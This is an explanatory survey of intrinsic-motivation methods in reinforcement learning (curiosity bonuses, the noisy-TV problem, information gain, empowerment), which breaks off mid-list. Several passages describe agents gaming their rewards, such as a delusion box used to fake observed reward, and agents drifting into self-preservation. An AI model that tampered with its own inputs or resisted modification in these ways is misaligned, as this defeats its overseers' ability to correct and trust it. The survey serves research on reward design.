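They also removed the signal that tells the learning algorithm when an episode has ended, since it can reveal a lot about the task. In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks, an agent given a reward of +1 for every step it stays alive will score well, because a longer game means more bricks hit. A curiosity bonus is never negative, so it also rewards survival if the agent can receive nothing after death. The researchers therefore kept adding up the reward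 across deaths, so that dying was just a change from one screen to another.

"Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" compared four ways of encoding the screen for the forward model. A good encoding should be compact, contain the information that matters, and stay stable during training, because changes in the encoding would alter the bonus for reasons unrelated to the game.

| Features | Source | Compact | Keeps what matters | Fixed during training |
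|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | The raw screen | No | Yes | Yes |
| Random | An untrained network | Maybe | Maybe | Yes |
| Autoencoder | A network that learns to compress and rebuild the screen | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inverse-dynamics | A network that learns to infer the action | Yes | Maybe | No |

Pixels worked badly everywhere. Autoencoder features did fairly well but were unstable, so the researchers used the other two types for the full set of Atari games. Agents with inverse-dynamics features outscored a randomly acting agent in 75 per cent of these games, and agents with random features did so in 70 per cent. For most of the training period, the shares were 71 and 67 per cent.

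Random play is a weak baseline, but these agents had no information about the score. Burda and colleagues suggest that the result reflects how games are designed. A player who makes progress usually gets to see new things, so seeking new things often earns points. A bonus for surprise might match the task much less often in a warehouse or an office.

*Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey* were exceptions among the games, as the curious agent could do worse than random play. Burda and colleagues say this happens when the score has little to do with exploration or when the agent explores inefficiently. In some games, they observed behaviour that seemed to minimise the score.

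An agent rewarded for surprise can become skilled at something other than the task. In *Pong*, episodes kept getting longer while the score levelled off, because the agent was maximising bounces rather than points. When curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies became so long that the game emulator broke down and began cycling randomly through background colours.

The type of features mattered more on new levels than on familiar ones. Agents trained on one daytime level of *Super Mario Bros.* learned another daytime level faster with either type. When the new level was set at night, only inverse-dynamics features helped. The agent also did much better with 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel instead of 128. It discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses, all without a task reward.

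### Caution and risk from the same reward

The agents in this study learned to avoid dying, although nobody had rewarded survival and the learning algorithm received no signal when a life ended. Death returned them to the start of the game, which they had seen so often that the model predicted it well. In *Breakout*, running out of lives restores the full wall of bricks. A half-broken wall is less familiar, so keeping the ball in play earns more bonus. Pathak and colleagues likewise saw their Mario agent dodge and kill enemies without being rewarded for it. They suggest that an agent killed early sees only a small part of the game, where its bonus soon runs out.

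This self-preservation is only a way to earn more bonus. Burda and colleagues write that death is "to be avoided only if it is boring". If dying led to an unfamiliar scene, the same reward would favour dying. Empowerment gives a more direct reason to stay alive, since a dead agent has no control over anything.

Once the distillation agent had collected all the task rewards it could reliably get in *Montezuma's Revenge*, it often kept interacting with hazards. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in *Pitfall!*. They tentatively suggest that the agent does this because dangerous situations are hard to reach and so remain rare in its experience. In one episode they examined, the bonus rose sharply when the agent narrowly escaped an enemy, but also at several moments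 when it lost a life.

The same reward can make an agent both cautious and willing to take risks. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 has reached new ground that earns a bonus of 0.1 per step. If the bonus continued indefinitely, the agent's position would be worth 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. If the agent died, it would return to the start and have to cross 200 steps of familiar ground, which earn nothing, to get back. The start is therefore worth only 0.99²⁰⁰ × 10, or about 1.3, so dying lowers the value of the agent's position by about 8.7. If attempting a jump over a skull earns a bonus of 1, the jump is worth the risk only when the chance of dying is below about 12 per cent.

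Later, the agent has explored everything within reach, and ordinary ground earns only 0.001 per step, so its position is worth 0.1 and dying loses it less than 0.09 of that. The bonus for the jump has fallen too, but only to 0.05, because the agent has seen fewer screens of that kind. The jump is now worth attempting even if the agent dies more than half the time.

Task reward adds to this change. A "game over" also makes the agent lose any rewards it knows how to get but hasn't yet collected. Once it has collected them, it has much less task reward to lose.

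How the designer treats "game over" also affects how cautious the agent is. If the program stops counting future bonuses at that point, an agent that dies in the first example loses the full 10. If the program keeps counting and the agent restarts only 20 steps from new ground, it loses about 1.8. Burda and colleagues argue that stopping the count could make an agent too averse to risk, and their agents explored more rooms when the count continued. They did stop counting task reward at "game over", because otherwise an agent could collect a reward near the start, end the game deliberately and repeat.

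The program was still giving the agent the bonus and training its policy during the skull-jumping. It also kept rescaling the bonus, which can stop a fading bonus from becoming negligible. The behaviour is therefore not evidence that a drive persists after its bonus has gone.

### Exploration in a world without restarts

All of these agents could die thousands of times and try again. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, examine exploration in environments that never restart. Their main theorem concerns agents with a very strong guarantee, called strong asymptotic optimality. The guarantee covers every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. In each one, the agent must eventually do almost as well as possible from wherever it is:

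$$V^{*}(h_t) - V^{\pi}(h_t) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1}$$

Here h_t is everything that has happened before time t, V^π is the expected discounted reward under the agent's policy π, and V* is the same quantity under the best policy. Both values are scaled between 0 and 1. An agent that has fallen into a trap can still satisfy the condition, because the best policy would do no better from inside the trap.

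The theorem also assumes that no course of action in the real environment has a value that approaches 1, meaning near-maximal reward forever. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption "No Heaven". Under it, every conceivable event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible, roughly, if the agent stops getting recognisable opportunities to bring it about with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of ability before it could no longer destroy itself.

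The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a lever is always within reach, and the agent pulls it 50 times and then never again. A second world could be identical except that the 51st pull brings maximum reward forever. The agent's experience would be the same in both worlds, so it would stop after 50 pulls in both. In the second world, it would always be one pull away from a value of 1, while its own value stayed clearly lower. That gap would never close, which contradicts the guarantee, so the agent must pull the lever infinitely often. The same argument applies to any finite plan that a computer could specify, as long as the agent keeps getting the chance to carry it out.

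If each pull has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n pulls is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this upper limit is about 37 per cent after 1,000 pulls and 0.005 per cent after 10,000. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, so he could never be sure he wasn't missing out. An agent with the guarantee would have to keep testing such ideas. Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for agents that only have to be nearly optimal on average over time.

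The theorem does not show that an ordinary curiosity bonus leads to destruction. The bonuses described above have no guarantee that covers every computable environment, so an agent that uses one may stop pulling the lever after 50 tries. A policy with frozen weights has no such guarantee either. The theorem also concerns the limit of infinite time and gives no time by which the agent must meet a trap.

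Giving up on exploration can even be the best choice. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives nothing until some unknown time, after which it always gives 1, but the agent initially believes there is a 50 per cent chance that this time will never come. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action once at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes about 99 per cent certain that the action will never give a reward. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, so an agent that maximises expected reward stops trying.

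A bonus that comes without a guarantee can still be unsafe. A novelty bonus is typically largest for things the agent has never tried, and one attempt at a fatal action is enough to destroy the agent. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that explores only by letting a mentor, such as a human pilot, choose its actions. It defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more. They prove that the probability of deferring falls to zero over time and that, under a condition on how far ahead the agent plans, it eventually performs at least as well as the mentor. Its exploration is safe only if the mentor can avoid the dangers.

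## Why does randomness trap curious agents, and which repairs work?

A surprise-seeking agent can also get stuck in a safe place if something there is random. The standard example is a television showing static. No model can predict the next frame, so the prediction error stays high and the agent keeps watching. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

### The error that learning cannot remove

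A fair coin is a simpler case. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, a model that predicts the number q has an average squared error of

$$0.25 + (q - 0.5)^2$$

Learning can bring the second term to zero by moving q to 0.5, but nothing reduces the first. Statisticians call the removable part epistemic uncertainty and the permanent part aleatoric uncertainty.

Suppose the model predicts the average of the flips so far. Its expected error on the next flip is then 0.25 + 0.25/n after n flips:

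| Flips so far | Expected squared error | Expected fall after one more flip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.275 | 0.0023 |
| 100 | 0.2525 | 0.000025 |

A prediction-error bonus settles at 0.25 and stays there for as long as the agent keeps flipping the coin, but a bonus for learning progress, which is the fall in error, goes to zero.

The coin also draws the agent away from things it could still learn. Suppose the model of the quantity that is always 1 starts by predicting 0 and reduces its error by 20% on each visit. The first four visits earn bonuses of 1, 0.64, 0.41 and 0.26, but the fifth would earn only 0.17. An agent that could get a bonus of 0.25 by flipping a familiar coin would leave after the fourth visit, when the model still predicts 0.59 instead of 1.

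Burda and colleagues point out that a weak model or an incomplete view of the environment has the same effect as true noise. For example, a lamp might be on whenever exactly one of two switches is up, with all four settings equally common. To an agent that cannot see the switches, the lamp behaves like a coin flip, so the agent's best prediction is 0.5 and its squared error is 0.25. A second agent that sees both switches does no better if its model can only add up a fixed contribution from each, because its best prediction is still 0.5 for every setting. Both agents get the same bonus they would get from a real coin, even though a better sensor would help the first and a more flexible model would help the second, while neither would help with the coin.

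### A television with a remote control

Burda and colleagues had not noticed this problem in their game experiments, so they tested for it in a maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and earned a task reward only when it reached the goal. An agent trained on the task reward alone never found the goal, but one that also received a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time. They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched the television to a random channel.

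Burda and colleagues wrote that the television slowed learning "drastically". They published learning curves but did not calculate how many times slower it was. In long enough runs, some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently, though the researchers do not explain how. The agents may have sometimes reached the goal by chance, after which the task reward could compete with the bonus for changing channels.

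The remote control matters because the curiosity module's encoder keeps whatever helps it infer the agent's last action. The encoder can ignore a television that changes by itself. But when the agent holds the remote control, a new picture is good evidence that the agent pressed the button, so the encoder has to represent the picture.

Suppose the encoder represents three channels as 0, 1 and 2, and the button switches to one of the other two at random. From channel 0, the next value is 1 or 2, so the best prediction is 1.5 and the squared error is 0.25 either way, as with the coin. Random features have the same problem, because the output of an untrained network also changes with the picture.

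*Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) reports a natural version of this trap in the Atari game *Bank Heist*, in which the player drives a getaway car through mazes and robs banks. Whenever the car leaves a maze and comes back, the banks appear in random places. An agent trained only on the curiosity module's bonus kept driving in and out while dropping dynamite, whose explosions it also could not predict. It scored well because banks sometimes appeared on top of the car. But as its score rose, the share of the maze it covered fell sharply, so the score was a misleading measure of its exploration.

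### Rewarding progress

Some repairs keep the prediction error but subtract the part that will remain. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, write such bonuses in a common form:

$$b = \text{current error} - \text{baseline}$$

The ordinary prediction-error bonus has a baseline of zero, so it rewards the agent for the model's entire error. One-step learning progress, a simple version of the repair Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, subtracts the error that remains after the model has trained once on the new observation.

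This baseline can reward the agent for noise, because training on an observation brings the prediction closer to that observation even when it is pure chance. Suppose the model correctly gives a fair coin a 0.5 chance of heads, the coin lands heads, and the update moves the prediction a fifth of the way to 1, from 0.5 to 0.6. The error on that flip falls from 0.5 to 0.4, so the agent receives a bonus of 0.1. If the next flip is tails, the prediction falls to 0.48 and the agent receives another 0.12, although the model has learned nothing about the coin. To avoid this, the program must either measure progress on flips the model hasn't trained on or make the model's updates smaller as it learns.

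Linke, Ady and colleagues (2019) studied the second solution in *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward*. At each step, their agent chose which of four numbers to sample, and the program kept a separate estimate of each. One number was constant, one drifted slowly, and two varied randomly around a fixed average. A sensible agent would soon concentrate on the drifting number, because more samples of the others would not improve the estimates much.

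The estimates of the two noisy numbers never settle if updates have a fixed relative size. Linke and colleagues therefore used Autostep, a method that adjusts the size of the updates. It makes updates smaller when the errors keep changing sign, which suggests noise, and keeps them large when the errors mostly have the same sign, which suggests that the target is moving. They compared 14 bonuses and found that simple rewards for how much an estimate changed worked well if the learners could adjust their updates in this way.

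They also found that bonuses for learning progress can work badly when the targets keep moving. An estimate may lag behind a drifting target by a constant amount, so its error never falls and the agent earns no bonus, even though the estimate would soon become outdated if the agent stopped sampling.

### Estimating the noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues instead train the model to estimate how noisy each outcome is. Their network has two outputs, a prediction and a variance v, which says how far the outcome is likely to stray from the prediction. With e as the prediction error, training minimises the average of

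$$\frac{e^2}{2v} + \frac{1}{2}\log v$$

The first term penalises a v that is too small for the actual errors, and the second penalises a large v. For a fair coin and a prediction of 0.5, the total is about 0.10 at v = 0.1, −0.19 at v = 0.25 and 0.13 at v = 1. The minimum is at 0.25, the true variance. The bonus is e² − ηv, where η sets the weight on the noise estimate v. At η = 1, the bonus for the coin is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

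Their first test used pairs of handwritten digits. The same image always followed a zero, while a random digit from 2 to 9 followed a one. The ordinary bonus stayed much higher for the random pairs, while the corrected bonus became about equal for both kinds of pair. They then placed agents in small grid worlds of four or six rooms, where one action filled about half of the next observation with random numbers. An agent with an ordinary error bonus visited far fewer places when this action was available, while the noise-estimating agent was almost unaffected.

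The researchers added an action to *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders* that replaced the next game frame with photographs. When this "television" was available, the noise-estimating agent outscored agents using raw prediction error, the curiosity module or random network distillation. A large enough supply of new pictures kept distillation's curiosity bonus high, even though the method is supposed to resist noise. Without the television, the noise-estimating agent, which predicted raw pixels, did worse than distillation and the curiosity module.

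The method, combined with the curiosity module's features, also worked in *Bank Heist*. The car covered more of the maze but scored badly.

The main weakness is that the variance output is trained on the total error, which includes error that more experience would remove. In an unfamiliar room, the model might have a squared error of 0.4. If the variance estimate reaches 0.4 before the prediction improves, the bonus disappears while the agent still has much to learn. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not separate the two kinds of error cleanly. They also warn that its noise estimates can be unreliable for unfamiliar data, which is where an exploring agent most needs them.

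### Curiosity-Critic

Bhaskara and Wang propose a different baseline. They start from the total reduction in the model's error on everything the agent has visited. If future reductions count as much as immediate ones, the intermediate terms cancel, and each visit contributes its current error minus the error that will remain at the end of training.

Nobody knows the final error in advance, so a second network, the critic, learns to estimate it. After each update of the model, the critic trains on the error that remains. Because it learns from errors across many visits and similar places, its estimate is less noisy than a single measurement. Learning how hard something is to predict should be easier than learning to predict it. If the critic's estimate is too low for a noisy place, the agent keeps returning, and each visit gives the critic another example to correct it.

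They tested the method in a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each cell in the left half always showed the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while cells in the right half showed a new random pattern on every visit. The agent started just inside the noisy half. After 35,000 steps, the researchers measured the model's average error on the learnable cells. The results are averages over five runs:

| How the agent explored | Final error on learnable cells | Time in the learnable half, last 5,000 steps |
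|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.114 | About 0% |
| Random network distillation on the patterns | 6.842 | 1.3% |
| Visit count | 5.588 | 58.7% |
| One-step learning progress | 2.939 | 32.2% |
| Random movement | 2.348 | 42.6% |
| Random network distillation on positions | 2.220 | 52.8% |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.858 | 70.9% |
| Same method, given the true noise level | 1.736 | 95.3% |

One-step learning progress performed far better than raw prediction error but worse than moving at random. Bhaskara and Wang attribute the shortfall against random movement to spurious rewards from noisy cells, as in the coin example. The model's error fell below 3.0 after 13,400 steps with Curiosity-Critic and after 34,400 with one-step progress. The critic's estimate for the noisy cells came within 5 per cent of the true value by step 400.

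The raw prediction-error agent stayed trapped even though it moved at random 30 per cent of the time. These random moves were evidently not enough to overcome its attraction to a whole region of noise.

Time in the learnable half does not explain all the results. Bhaskara and Wang say the count bonus did badly because it kept sending the agent to noisy cells. But the random agent spent more time in those cells late in training and finished with less than half the count-bonus agent's error. An agent with a simpler critic, which stored a separate estimate for each cell, reached an error of 1.912 while spending only 32.0 per cent of its late training in the learnable half. The order of visits may matter too, since one network has to retain the patterns of every cell.

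Random movement was also a strong baseline in this grid, which had no obstacles and placed the agent next to the learnable half. It would probably do much worse in a maze. Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tested the method on games or robots, and they did not compare it with groups of models or bonuses based on information gain.

### Rewarding reduced uncertainty

Information gain avoids prediction error altogether. The agent assigns a probability to each hypothesis about its environment and updates these probabilities after every observation. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, define the gain as the fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

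$$\text{gain} = \text{entropy before} - \text{entropy after}$$

Suppose an agent thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. If the coin lands tails, the agent knows it is fair and gains the whole bit. If it lands heads, the probability of a two-headed coin rises to two thirds, for a gain of about 0.08 bits. Tails has a probability of one quarter, so the expected gain is about 0.31 bits. Once the agent is certain that the coin is fair, further flips bring no gain, even though the agent still cannot predict them.

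The difficulty is keeping track of the hypotheses. Aslanides and colleagues note that even a 6 by 6 grid with two types of tile has 2³⁶ possible layouts, or about 70 billion. They avoid this by tracking each tile separately, but a video game has no such obvious division. The gain also depends on the hypotheses the designer includes. An agent that considers only different degrees of randomness for the lamp with two switches will conclude that the lamp behaves like a fair coin and lose interest, escaping the trap without ever discovering the rule.

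Disagreement between models is an approximation that takes less computation. The program trains several models and pays a bonus equal to the variance of their predictions. If three models predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for a fair coin, the variance is 0.06. With enough flips, all three predictions approach 0.5 and the bonus approaches zero. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta proposed a version of this bonus in 2019. Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested the measure in a small simulation where an agent could sample either a smooth curve or pure noise, and disagreement fell over time for both.

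Training several models takes more computing power. Models of the same type can also fail in the same way. If none of them can represent the rule for the lamp, they will all settle on 0.5, and their agreement will make the lamp look fully understood.

### Agents that seek only knowledge

These practical methods are all limited by their models. Some theorists removed that limitation by studying agents with unlimited computing power, which consider every environment a computer program could produce. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* describes one whose only goal is to explore its world as well as possible.

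An early version of the knowledge-seeking agent seeks the observations it considers least likely. This works in an environment without randomness, because an unexpected observation always rules out some hypotheses. In a random environment, an unlikely observation may reveal nothing. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) explains that noise distracts this agent from identifying its environment. The agent still counts 1 bit for every flip of a coin it knows to be fair.

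In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) corrected this by making information gain the objective. They proved that the new agent does not treat noise as information and avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. It also learns to predict the results of actions it does not take.

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what such ideal agents would do if they could choose their own observations. They imagine a "delusion box" between the environment and the agent's sensors. As part of each action, the agent writes a small program for the box, which can pass the real observation on or replace it with another. They compare four agents:

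- **Reinforcement-learning agent:** This agent uses the box to set its observed reward permanently to the maximum.
- **Goal-seeking agent:** Its goal is defined by what it observes, so it has the box produce the right observations. An agent whose goal was to see the view from a mountain top would display the view without climbing.
- **Prediction-seeking agent:** It earns reward for correct predictions, so it makes the box output something perfectly predictable.
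- **Knowledge-seeking agent:** It does not use the box consistently, because observations it has written itself tell it nothing new and hide the environment it could be learning about.

Ring and Orseau also calculate how probable the reinforcement-learning agent must consider the box's existence before it is certain to use it. With rewards between 0 and 1, the agent will use the box at the latest when that probability exceeds 1/(2 − r), where r is the average reward it expects without the box. This threshold rises with r, from two thirds at r = 0.5 to about 91 per cent at r = 0.9.

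The result for the knowledge-seeking agent is less certain because Ring and Orseau argue informally about an agent that already knows its environment, and only expect a learning agent to behave similarly. Their agent is also the early kind that seeks unlikely observations, and their environments contain no chance. If the box could display truly random static, it would act as a noisy television inside the agent's own sensors. An ordinary curious agent might be trapped even without true randomness, by a program that generates numbers too complicated for its model to predict.

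Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and change the agent's code. A change to that code is the only remaining threat to the reinforcement-learning agent's maximum reward. In the special case they analyse, this agent does best by behaving exactly like one designed only to survive. The knowledge-seeking agent still behaves as intended but becomes more cautious.

*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* suggests defining an agent's goal by the state of the world in its model, so that false observations would no longer satisfy the goal. This requires an accurate model. In the article's example, an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer might shoot itself while trying to dry its hair.

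### A persistent drive or a wrong measure?

An agent that changes channels thousands of times is still earning the bonus each time, so its behaviour does not count as persistence, though it may look compulsive. The measure is at fault because it rewards all prediction error, when the designer wanted to reward only the error that learning can remove.

The ideal agents support this view. Noise distracts even an agent with unlimited computing power if its objective is to see unlikely things, and replacing that objective with information gain removes the distraction. The grid experiment also supports it. Its learning agents used the same method to choose actions and the same type of model, but some spent nearly all of their late training in the noise, while others spent less than a third of it there.

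These experiments gave each agent one type of bonus from the start, so they do not show what happens when a designer corrects the bonus of an agent that is already trapped. If that agent is still learning, it should change channels less often as other actions earn more reward, but if its weights are frozen, it would continue as before.

A lifetime curiosity bonus normally fades as the agent learns, so the task reward guides late training. But noise removes this safeguard, because the prediction-error bonus for watching static never shrinks. Training keeps strengthening the habit of watching it until the designer intervenes or the agent finds something that earns more reward.

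## What does an agent that maximises empowerment optimise?

Unlike a bonus for surprise, a bonus for control does not reward random changes that the agent cannot influence. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed such a measure, called empowerment, and summarised the idea as "everything else being equal, keep your options open". In the board game Othello, a player with more available moves is usually better off. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) gives the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open.

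Empowerment measures how many different outcomes the agent can reliably bring about and tell apart with its own sensors. This can differ from the number of available moves, because two moves may lead to the same result and one move may lead to any of several.

### Control measured in bits

Klyubin and colleagues treat the agent's surroundings as a communication channel. The agent sends a message by choosing an action, A, and receives it by observing what follows, S'. The mutual information between the two is the amount, in bits, that the observation reveals on average about the action. It depends on how often the agent takes each action, since an agent that always does the same thing sends no message. The channel capacity is the highest mutual information that any set of action probabilities can achieve, and the empowerment of a state s is that capacity:

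$$E(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s)$$

For n-step empowerment, A is a sequence of n actions and S' is the observation after the last one. The calculation assumes that the agent chooses the whole sequence in advance and does not react to observations along the way.

There are two ways to write the mutual information, using the entropy H as the measure of uncertainty:

$$I(A;S' \mid s) = H(S' \mid s) - H(S' \mid A, s) = H(A \mid s) - H(A \mid S', s)$$

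The middle expression is the uncertainty about the outcome minus the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) uses this form. The expression on the right is the uncertainty about the action minus the uncertainty that remains once the outcome is known.

If every action has a certain result, empowerment is simply the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes. Suppose an agent on a square grid can move in four directions or stay where it is, and its sensor reports its position:

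| Starting cell | One step ahead | Two steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 13 cells, 3.70 bits |
| Corner | 3 cells, 1.58 bits | 6 cells, 2.58 bits |
| Walled in on all sides | 1 cell, 0 bits | 1 cell, 0 bits |

In the corner, two of the four moves run into walls and have the same effect as staying. An agent that chose its five actions equally often would stay put three fifths of the time, and the mutual information would be 1.37 bits. It reaches 1.58 bits if each of the three outcomes happens a third of the time, which is why the definition takes a maximum over action probabilities. In the walled-in cell, no action changes the agent's position, so the score is zero.

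Unreliable actions give an agent less empowerment. Suppose a lamp switch has on and off positions, and each puts the lamp in the intended state 90 per cent of the time. If the agent chooses both positions equally often, the uncertainty about the lamp is 1 bit. Once the position is known, 0.47 bits remain, so the empowerment is 0.53 bits. It would be 1 bit if the switch always worked and zero if it worked half the time.

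If a second lamp beside the switch flickers at random, it adds 1 bit to the uncertainty about the outcome, bringing it to 2 bits. It also adds 1 bit to the uncertainty that remains once the switch position is known, bringing that to 1.47 bits. The difference is still 0.53 bits, so the noise does not increase empowerment.

The television with a remote control is a harder case. If pressing the button always changes the picture to a random new one, the agent controls whether the picture changes but not what appears. On its own, the button provides 1 bit of empowerment, however many channels there are. A remote that could select any of eight channels would provide 3 bits. More channels therefore increase the reward only if the agent can choose among them.

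### A score for states

The action probabilities in the definition are hypothetical. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, stress that these probabilities differ from the policy the agent actually follows. Empowerment depends on the state and on how the environment responds to actions, regardless of how the agent usually behaves. On the open floor, an agent that always stands still has the same one-step empowerment, 2.32 bits, as one that moves around.

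An agent can therefore increase its score only by changing its situation. It can walk out of a corner or remove the walls that form it. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv add in a companion paper, *Empowerment*, that an agent could also modify its own sensors and actuators. Mathematically, walking to a better place and rebuilding a bad one are both changes of state, but Salge and colleagues point out that they differ in practice, because a second agent could use whatever the first one built.

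The simplest empowerment-maximising agent predicts the state that would follow each available action, computes that state's empowerment, and takes the action with the highest expected value. This greedy method can get stuck if every neighbouring state has lower empowerment than the present one, even when a much better state is a few steps away. The designer can instead give the agent its empowerment, E(s), as a reward at every step and train it with ordinary reinforcement learning, so that it plans further ahead.

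### Computing and estimating it

The standard method for computing empowerment in small problems is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. It starts with a guess for the action probabilities, compares the outcome of each action with the average outcome, and raises the probability of the actions whose outcomes differ most from the average. It repeats these steps until the probabilities converge.

In the corner of the grid, the algorithm might start by giving each of the five actions a probability of one fifth. Three of them leave the agent where it is, so it stays put 60 per cent of the time and reaches each of the two neighbouring cells 20 per cent of the time. The algorithm divides each action's probability by the probability of its outcome, which gives one third for each of the three redundant actions and 1 for each of the two real moves. It then rescales these values to add up to one, which gives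 the redundant actions a combined probability of one third and each real move one third. This is the best solution, reached in a single round, though noisy environments usually take many.

Empowerment is hard to compute because the number of action sequences grows rapidly with their length. With five possible actions, there are 3,125 sequences of length five but almost 10 million of length ten. The algorithm also has to go through all possible outcomes, and a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible versions.

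Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this enumeration by training a neural network, q, to infer which actions the agent took from the states before and after them. If π(a|s) is the probability with which the program samples an action or action sequence a, each sample earns

$$\log q(a \mid s, s') - \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

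The reward is high if the action was hard to guess beforehand but easy to infer afterwards. Its average is a variational lower bound on the true mutual information, which means that the average never exceeds the true value and equals it only when q gives the correct probabilities.

In the unreliable switch example, the program tries both positions equally often, so π is 0.5. After seeing whether the lamp is lit, an accurate network gives a probability of 0.9 to the position that normally produces that result. The reward is log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits, when the switch works, and log₂(0.1/0.5), or −2.32 bits, when it fails. The average is 0.53 bits, as before. An overconfident network that gave 0.99 instead of 0.9 would lower the average to 0.32 bits, and one that gave each position 0.5 would lower it to zero.

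This bonus rewards successful inference, whereas the curiosity module's bonus rewards failed predictions. It therefore underestimates empowerment in states where the network has not yet learned to recognise the effects of actions.

Mohamed and Rezende compared their estimate of empowerment with the exact value in environments of at most 400 states, using images as input and a horizon of five steps. In a map with two rooms, the estimated and exact values had a correlation of 1.00. Both methods gave the highest scores to the same places, such as the middle of a large room and areas near the doors between rooms. The comparison provides little evidence of how accurate the estimate is in environments too large for an exact calculation, where it would be most useful.

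The same kind of reward can train an agent to discover skills. *Diversity Is All You Need*, a 2018 paper by Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, describes DIAYN, a method that draws a skill number z at random at the start of each episode and gives it to the policy. A network estimates the probability q(z|s) of that number from each state s the agent visits, and the reward for the state is log q(z|s) − log p(z). With eight equally likely skills, the reward is 3 bits for a state that identifies the skill with certainty and zero for one that reveals nothing about it. The policy therefore learns eight behaviours that lead to recognisably different states. Empowerment ranks states by what the agent could do there, while DIAYN trains the agent to do different things. The reward doesn't depend on whether the skills are useful, so an agent that falls over in a different place for each skill could still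 receive the full 3 bits.

### Balancing without being told to

*Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) applies empowerment to a control problem in which an agent pushes a cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons. A pole is hinged to the top of the cart, and the agent's reward has no term for balancing it. The program computes ten-step empowerment from the 1,024 possible sequences of pushes and the resulting angle of the pole, sorted into 101 bins. At each step, the agent pushes in the direction that leads to the higher expected empowerment.

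In a pole-balancing task, an agent that maximises empowerment keeps the pole upright. When the pole is near vertical, the agent's pushes determine where it will be ten steps later. If the pole leans beyond a critical angle, it will fall whatever the agent does, and empowerment drops to zero.

A pole that leans to one side while swinging back towards the vertical scores up to 0.07 bits more than an upright pole. A person could place the system in such a state by hand, but the agent cannot reach it with the pushes available. The balancing therefore depends on both the score and which states the agent can reach and sustain.

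In a harder version of the task, the agent has to swing a pendulum up from below. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) uses a motor too weak to lift the pendulum directly, so the agent has to swing it back and forth to build up energy. With three versions of the empowerment calculation, the pendulum reached the top after about 13, 10 and 10 seconds, and the agent then needed only very small forces to hold it there. The policy in *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (2017) also learned to swing a pendulum up reliably, without knowing the equations of motion in advance.

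These tasks suit empowerment unusually well because the position the designer wants also gives the agent the most control. If the task were to bring the pendulum to rest at the bottom, the same agent would work against that goal. In *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, Catenacci Volpi and Polani acknowledge that the most empowered state will not generally be the goal, but find that the two coincide surprisingly often.

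Jung and colleagues computed three-step empowerment for a simulated taxi that has to collect a passenger and drive to a destination. Empowerment rose near a waiting passenger, and near the destination once the passenger was on board, because the taxi could then pick up or drop off as well as move. It therefore marked the important stages of the task without any task reward. But an agent could keep its empowerment high by waiting at the destination with the passenger still in the car, because empowerment depends on being able to drop the passenger off, whether or not the agent does so.

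### Rebuilding the surroundings

Salge and colleagues (2014) put agents in a world of blocks that they could alter, similar to the computer game *Minecraft*. An agent could move, pick up or place a block, destroy the block it was carrying, or do nothing. With 12 actions and a horizon of 15 steps, there were about 15 million billion possible sequences, so the program sampled 1,000 at random for each state it considered and counted the different agent positions they led to.

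The first experiment used three agents with the same decision rule but different bodies. Each started on top of five layers of earth in a world 3 blocks wide, 3 deep and 8 high, and took 1,000 actions:

- **Climbing agent:** This agent could step up one block at a time. It usually dug down first and then used the blocks to build staircases to the upper levels.
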